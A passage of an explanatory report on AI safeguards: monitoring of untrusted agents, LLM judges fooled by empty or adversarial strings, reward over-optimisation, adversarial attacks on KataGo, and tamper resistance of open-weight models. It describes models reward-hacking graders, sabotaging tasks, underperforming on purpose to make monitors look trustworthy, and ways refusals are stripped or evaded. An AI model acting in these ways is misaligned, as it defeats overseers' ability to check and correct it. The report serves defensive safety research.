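So methods developed for one adversary are clearly useful against the other, but monitoring untrusted models takes more compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute being monitored, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's final cascade. Much of the extra compute may be unavoidable, because identifying one step as sabotage often requires understanding the long task it belongs to.

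The thresholds have to change as well. Anthropic's cascade refused about 0.05% of user traffic. If a monitor flagged 0.05% of an agent's steps by mistake, a task of 10,000 steps would produce five false alarms on average, and a developer that stopped the agent each time would get little work out of it. As in Anthropic's cascade, only the later layers have to keep false alarms this rare, so OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms. OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic straight to the reviewing model.

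OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag to the next layer. This works well for finding repeated misbehavior, because if a model does something 100 times, the sample will almost certainly include at least one instance. But if a hostile model acts only once, there is a 95% chance that the sample will miss it, so random checks are much less useful against such a model than against a user who needs many answers.

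Training data carries over least. Users supply a constant stream of real jailbreak attempts, but developers have few confirmed cases of a model deliberately working against them, so they have to rely more on simulations and related kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire, for example, found a clear internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and built probes that detect it. Such probes might miss a model that sabotages its work for some other reason. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

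The harms are different too. Developers could reuse the method behind Constitutional Classifiers by replacing its rules about chemical weapons with rules about data theft or tampering. But instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, while the same action by an agent can be routine or harmful. Deleting a log file might free up space on one server and destroy evidence on another. The monitor therefore needs information about the agent's task and permissions.

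Red-teaming can also be used to test monitors of untrusted models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists it alongside tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic, and the company also directs teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research environments. These exercises can reveal many weaknesses, but they depend on the attacker making a real effort. A company can reward human testers for every successful attack, but a hostile model would have a reason to attack badly so that its developer trusted the monitor too much. Astra has already shown that it can underperform without being noticed.

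## Can AI judges and overseers withstand the models they assess?

A model in training can get thousands or millions of chances to fool its grader, far more than the few an untrusted model may get to fool a monitor. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, even when the grader is wrong, and this doesn't require the model to detect that it is being graded.

### A judge that overrates long answers

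Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer customers, and a reply of $L$ sentences is worth $10L - L^2$ points to the customer. Extra sentences help up to the fifth, and after that they waste the customer's time. The company uses a language model as the judge, which gives 6 points too many for every sentence, so its score is $16L - L^2$.

| Sentences in the reply | Value to the customer | Judge's score |
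|---|---|---|
| 3 (before training) | 21 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 | 55 |
| 6 | 24 | 60 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 |

Training makes the replies longer, which helps customers at first. Beyond five sentences, adding length hurts customers but still raises the judge's score. Training settles on eight-sentence replies, which leave customers worse off than they were before training.

If the company had tested the judge on ordinary replies of one to five sentences, the judge would have ranked every pair correctly. Its mistake matters only for replies that the chatbot rarely wrote until training pushed it to write them.

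The company could correct the judge for length, but other mistakes would remain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate judge. These methods also trained models past the point where their answers were best. Correcting for length did not prevent this and may have made it worse.

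### Over-optimised reward models

A reward model is a judge that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Over-optimisation happens when training pushes the reward model's score so far that the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

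They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the judge picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used a standard quantity called KL divergence, and defined $d$ as its square root. The true score $R$ followed these curves:

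$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the judge's mistakes reduce it. With best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Best-of-$n$ sampling moves slowly along this curve because its KL divergence is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

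Larger reward models and more training data both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many human ratings would make a given amount of training safe.

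Random errors in the judge's scores would be much less harmful. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves. The share of any gain in score that reflects real improvement is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues found that quality did fall, so either the noise was more extreme than assumed here or the judges had systematic faults, like the judge that overrates length.

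### Judges that approve empty answers

Developers now often use a language model to mark answers to maths and science questions during training. This judge sees the question, a correct reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the model got it right. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these correct despite having the reference answers.

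Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers, including a single blank space and a colon, on many judges and five sets of questions. The table compares the results with each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers approved, average | Empty answers approved, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
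| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did, but approved more than four times as many empty answers. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 12.4% of them on average. On one set of high-school maths problems, it accepted a blank space as the answer 57.7% of the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

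Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, a judge meant to reject empty answers, on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The extra examples did not reduce its agreement with people. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, since the same base model approved only 1.1% of empty answers when trained without the extra examples. The extra examples helped more in the worst case, where they lowered the approval rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

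*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) extended the small test of ten empty answers with a program that searched for more, using each judge's own predictions about what text would come next. Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one of the short strings they found won approval on more than 90% of the questions the judge had previously marked correctly. Master-RM, which had approved almost none of the original ten, approved between 2% and 10% when given strings found on other judges.

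These figures count an attack as successful if any string in a pool works, and a pool can contain hundreds. They also come from answers that contain the string alone. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a real but wrong solution, the average approval rate was 58.1% for the specialised judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Master-RM. These lower rates are a better guide to the risk, because a trained model is more likely to write a mixed answer than the string alone.

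The strings read like ordinary text, whereas automated jailbreaks of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced often look like gibberish, which a model in training would almost never write. A filter that blocks gibberish could therefore protect a chatbot from some jailbreaks without making a grader any safer. Outsiders can attack judges too. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a prompt injection optimised by a program to fool judges, and a way of splitting words with extra characters so that a judge misses harmful content.

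### What happens when training continues

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would find a judge's weaknesses by itself. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on 500 maths problems and used Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten training runs with the ordinary judge and ten with a version they had retrained on the strings from their search. Each run produced 8,000 answers.

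With the ordinary judge, five of the ten runs collapsed, which Li and colleagues defined as at least 200 wrong answers marked correct. The average was 655. In these runs and a similar set on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty. With the retrained judge, no run collapsed and the average fell to 42. The small model also learned more maths, reaching a true accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 15.4% with the ordinary judge.

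A judge called General-Verifier did much worse in training than its static test suggested. In that test, it approved less than 4% of answers made from the strings, the lowest rate of any judge. When Li and colleagues used it for training, all five runs collapsed. If a solution stopped before giving an answer, General-Verifier made one up and then approved it. Testing with a list of suspicious strings could not have revealed this fault, because it lay in how the judge handled unfinished solutions.

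### Superhuman Go programs and their defences

The attack on the superhuman Go program KataGo, described earlier, is the longest-running test of whether defences hold up against a trained adversary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) limited the adversary to ordinary Go moves but let it practise against a frozen copy of KataGo and run KataGo's neural network on any position, much as a model in training practises against a fixed judge.

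Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Amateur players can easily beat this adversary, because it is bad at Go and has only learned to exploit what KataGo misjudges.

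KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games (initially 0.08%) from positions with such rings. The old adversary then almost never won, but after more training against the improved program, it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. The table includes the rule against early passing for comparison.

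| Defence | Attack trained afterwards | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
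| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo is superhuman when it searches 64 positions, so it was playing at full strength in these tests. In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing, and the adversary revived one of its own dead groups. The nine rounds of training produced a program that usually beat every adversary it had trained against but did not usually beat the next one. The new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones to a human player, and beginners can easily learn to defend against all of them.

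The defences still made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against a program that searched 4,096 positions. The last-round adversary did much better, but its training took 26% of the defended program's computing power. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the research, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

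Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that learning to defend against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. But finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

The Go results show that high average skill does not automatically bring robustness. In some ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a language model, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the rules determine who has won. A judge of essays or software faces far more possible inputs and often has no agreed right answer.

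Other differences favour language models. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why it never learned to handle rings, since an opponent with the same blind spot would not exploit it. Language models instead learn from text by millions of people. A developer can also tell a language model about a known trick in plain words, whereas KataGo had to learn about rings from large numbers of practice games.

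The adversaries in Go could win only by exploiting KataGo's weaknesses, because they could not have learned to play better than KataGo with so little training. A model in training can also raise its score by doing the task properly. When Li and colleagues trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly approved answers, well below the tiny model's average of 655. They attribute the difference to the larger model solving more of the problems. Models may therefore be most likely to exploit the judge on tasks that are too hard for them to do honestly.

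### Do more capable models resist better?

Size alone does not reliably protect a model from attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), from FAR.AI, tested several families of language models on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. When models were trained on attacks, larger ones needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach the same robustness.

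The researchers also examined who gains when attacker and defender both double their computing power. The attacker gained at every model size tested. But the defender's position improved as models grew, and they think very large models with enough of this training might eventually give defenders the advantage.

The robustness of AI judges also varies unevenly with model size. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest approved the fewest empty answers but was nearly useless as a judge. Among the competent models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters were the most robust, and the two largest did worse.

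Giving a model more time to think has helped more consistently. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, with no training against attacks. Success rates fell for a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, more reasoning made the models less robust. A developer who uses a reasoning model as a judge should therefore keep its reasoning hidden from the model it grades.

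*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, so it may do little for a judge that hasn't been trained against attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, letting Qwen2.5-7B reason and then taking a majority vote over five attempts raised its average approval of empty answers from 12.6% to 40.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 66.8% to 50.9%.

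### When the overseer is the weaker model

When one model attacks another, its success may depend on which is more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so that they would agree to attack, and gave each attacker up to 25 attempts per forbidden request. The attackers used methods that people also use, such as role-play and emotional appeals.

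More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. If $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, the success rate roughly followed

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\delta + b)}}$$

where $k$ and $b$ differ between targets. To measure capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success declined slowly as the target caught up with the attacker, and rapidly once the target was ahead.

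From this curve, they predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. That would help misuse safeguards, since most hostile users are people with fixed abilities. But plans for scalable oversight often assume an overseer weaker than the model it oversees. The curve implies that such an overseer would be vulnerable to attack by that model, because the overseer is the target and $\delta$ is positive.

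Three findings are more encouraging. Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would predict, and suggest that heavy safety tuning was the reason. Specialised training worked for judges too, since Master-RM-7B approved fewer empty answers than the general-purpose models GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did, even when the reward model had only 12 million.

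However, the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment drifted towards the judge's mistakes because training rewarded this, not because they were trying to fool anyone. The outcome therefore depended on how far training pushed them rather than on how clever they were. Panfilov and colleagues instructed their attackers to get past the target, and the attackers used their abilities to do so. A capable model that wanted high marks for bad work would probably behave more like these attackers. None of these studies tested such a model against a weaker overseer trained to resist it.

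The judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests also had the correct answer, which an overseer assessing a new research result or a large piece of software does not have.

### Early stopping, fresh judges, ensembles and human checks

Since over-optimisation takes time, a developer can stop training before it sets in. Developers also commonly use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A developer still needs to know when to stop, and can't tell from the judge's score, which keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

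A limit on KL divergence also does little to prevent rare but serious behaviour. Suppose training raises the chance that a model inserts a security flaw from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and changes nothing else. The divergence would be only about 0.013, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. A limit loose enough to let training improve the model would allow this change.

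A fresh judge, one not used in training, can reveal that the training judge's scores have stopped reflecting quality, as the large reward model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The method works if the two judges make different mistakes. In Go, the original ring attack won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer before anyone adapted it, so testing against a fresh opponent would have shown that most of the adversary's apparent skill did not carry over. But further training produced the 78% win rate in the table. A developer who keeps training against each fresh judge will make its scores unreliable in the same way.

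Judges from the same model family may share more weaknesses. Li and colleagues found strings that fooled a small Llama judge and tried them on a much larger reward model, also built on Llama, which scores answers from 1 to 5. The share of a set of bad answers that the larger model scored at least 4 rose from 37.7% without the strings to 80.9% with them.

An ensemble uses several judges and can require all of them to approve an answer. If three judges each approve 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, all three approve only 0.1%. But if half of each judge's mistakes are on the same answers, all three approve at least 5%, and adding more judges with the same fault can't bring the rate below that. Training a model against the ensemble also makes these shared mistakes more common, because they are the only ones that still earn the model a reward.

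Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote is weaker still. If a judge is wrong about a certain answer 10% of the time, a majority of five independent votes is wrong about 1% of the time. If it is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely, and training steers a model towards answers that the judge consistently gets wrong.

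People can check a random sample of the graded answers, which works well for catching crude failures. In Li and colleagues' runs with the ordinary judge, about 8% of all answers were wrong ones that the judge had approved. Someone who read 50 random answers at that rate would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of these. With the retrained judge, the rate was about 0.5%, and the chance would fall to 23%. As judges improve, people therefore have to check more answers to find the remaining errors.

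A human reviewer also has to recognise the judge's mistake. Reward models learn from people's preferences, so if the people who rated the training examples favoured long or confident replies, the judge will give such replies higher scores, and a reviewer with the same taste will approve its verdicts. Gao and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because they treated the large reward model's scores as the truth. The company with the chatbot could look for it by counting how many customers write back with the same question.

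## Do open-weight models cancel the gains of closed ones?

Better safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Developers of open-weight models could change this by building in safeguards that survive retraining, and several groups have tried.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can skip the classifiers and retrain away the refusals. They can also search for jailbreaks on their own computer, where nobody else sees the failed attempts, so the chance of a ban, $c$ in the earlier formula, falls to zero.

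AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. AISI's testers had little need to modify the weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing when the UK and US institutes tested it together.

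Even an open-weight model that resisted every clever prompt could fail once somebody changed its weights. Resistance to such changes is known as tamper resistance. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, and $T_k(\theta)$ for every version that an attacker can make with $k$ steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment after a batch of examples. The model $f$ withstands $k$ steps on a dangerous task if

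$$f_{\theta'} \text{ refuses or fails the task for every } \theta' \in T_k(\theta)$$

A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little without a value of $k$, and testers can only try some of the possible versions.

Retraining can also make a model less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) pushed a small model, Qwen3-8B, so hard towards harmful answers that its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may be little help even if it answers every request. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

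### Training a model to resist retraining

One well-known defence, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training. The developer copies the model, retrains the copy on harmful examples for several steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next copy will be less harmful after the same treatment. If $a$ is a simulated attack, training minimises

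$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average harmfulness after an attack. The second penalises any loss of ordinary ability, weighted by $\lambda$.

Hossain and colleagues tested TAR and other defences in a study of 21 open-weight models. They used nine kinds of tampering attack and usually tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, because a defence may stop an attack at one setting and fail at another. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

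TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. It also reduced the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, although part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. A developer using TAR would give up much of the model's usefulness for a small gain in safety.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with harmful material in only 2% of the examples. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, lowered one model's score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. It lowered another model's score only to 0.41, and no defence withstood full-strength retraining. Hossain and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally remove some of them. Booster might still help against such accidents.

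Hossain and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 8 billion parameters, though preliminary tests on two larger ones gave similar results. They also cite a review that found designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outsiders have confirmed only several hundred. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple methods without retraining raised attack success rates against TAR and a second defence from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They attribute this to the defences leaving the harmful knowledge in the model and only stopping the model from using it.

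### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Redwood Research's plan for closed models was to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether this could also protect open-weight models. They listed terms from about 24,000 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and flagged every training document containing at least two of those terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, a little over 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

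O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the dangerous biology they had missed. The models still did poorly on it after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text, which quickly undid a competing defence, did not give the models this knowledge either.

Ten thousand steps of retraining is not much for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. But an attacker has to assemble such a dataset only once and can then share it.

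An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the supplied text. None of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the text.

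O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person could read it without the model. This argument is weaker for a novice who can find the paper but not understand it. Filtering should protect best where the important facts are hard to find.

| Safeguard | Retraining it withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Sometimes only a few harmful examples | Easy to remove |
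| TAR | No full-strength attack in Hossain and colleagues' tests | Large loss of general ability |
| Booster, tuned for a weak attack | 64 steps with 2% harmful data, on one model | Fails at full strength |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Facts supplied in the prompt |

The 10,000-step figure comes from the designers' own tests, on small models that answered multiple-choice questions. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

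Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up harmful behaviour almost anywhere in its training data. Hacking skill may be just as hard to filter out, because it overlaps so much with the programming skill that customers want.

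### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical skill and at least $1 million worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

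The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it on expert material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than o3 in hacking, where training helped very little. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

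OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to make known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

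Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have understated what an attacker could achieve, since their training data was limited. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a model can use information it never memorised.

OpenAI had also filtered its training data, but less strictly, by roughly halving several biology datasets. This made no clear difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. The two studies differ too much for a clean comparison, but they suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant text.

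The reassurance from this test did not last long. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, but Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Although the index doesn't measure biology or hacking specifically, a developer could no longer assume that open-weight models were weaker than o3.

### How far open models lag

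Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. This method counts an open model as caught up when the difference is statistically unclear. If open models must score strictly higher than the older closed model, the lag grows to six months. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months.

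AISI compared the hacking abilities of open models and older closed ones on 70 separate tasks and on simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the separate tasks, a lag of about 4 months. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of about 7 months. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

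| Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Separate hacking tasks, AISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It is slightly longer than most of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it isn't good evidence that the gap has widened.

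The true gap could be larger or smaller than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, both of which would make the gap larger. The gap could also be smaller because AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests give every model the same simple tools, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones.

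The next lag may also not resemble the last. AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which greatly increased what closed models could do in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months would mean open models catch up between August and November. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3 did better, but was also far behind the US models in the joint British and American tests that The Decoder describes.

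### How long a robust closed model protects

Suppose attackers need $J$ months to find a good jailbreak for a new closed model, and an equally capable open model appears after $L$ months. They have to wait

$$\min(J, L)$$

| Time needed to jailbreak the closed model | Wait if an open model follows in 4 months | Wait if it follows in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
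| 1 year | 4 months | 7 months |
| Never | 4 months | 7 months |

If an open model follows a closed one in four months, making the closed model withstand attacks for a month instead of a day adds almost a month of protection, but extending that resistance from one year to ten adds nothing.

If closed models are robust and open-weight models stay four months behind them, attackers have to wait four months after each closed release to get its new abilities. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models therefore limit how long each gain from closed models lasts, but they don't cancel it.

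AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. It helps defenders much more against hacking than against biological weapons. Four months may be enough to find and fix many flaws in widely used software, especially if defenders get the closed model before the public does, but it is far too short to develop and stockpile vaccines.

Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker may accept that if about 70 runs cost the same as one run of a closed model.

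### How closed safeguards affect the risk of open release

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that answers every request, which they used as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers can already do. Its conclusion depends on how well closed models resist jailbreaks.

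Suppose the best existing open model would let criminals cause $60 million of damage a year. A closed model would let them cause $90 million if they could jailbreak it easily. A developer is deciding whether to publish a new open model that would let criminals cause $100 million. Criminals use whichever model helps them most.

| | New open model stays unpublished | Developer publishes it |
|---|---|---|
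| Closed model is easy to jailbreak | $90 million | $100 million |
| Closed model is robust | $60 million | $100 million |

Publishing the new open model adds $10 million of damage if the closed model is easy to jailbreak, and $40 million if it is robust. Making the closed model robust prevents $30 million of damage if the open model stays unpublished, and none if the developer publishes it.

Some advocates of open release point out that anyone can jailbreak a closed model. This argument weakens as closed safeguards improve, and it was stronger in 2023 than it is for the best-defended models of 2026. Closed developers have a commercial interest in this debate, because better safeguards on their own products strengthen the case for restricting their open competitors.

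The calculation doesn't account for how small increases add up. If a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the damage attackers can already do, ten releases in a row could raise that damage by 63%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging absolute risk as well. An absolute limit prevents the gradual rise, but only if every developer at the open frontier respects it. Once one of them has published the $100 million model, keeping a second model of equal ability private doesn't reduce the damage attackers can do.

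Closed developers' safeguards may also lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. US officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. If the accusation is true, a closed developer that detects and bans the accounts used for distillation could slow its open-weight competitors, and its own safeguards would then be useful for longer. It would have to recognise distillation from requests that may each be harmless on their own, just as it has to recognise a dangerous task that a user has split into innocent questions.

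### The arguments for open release and for limits

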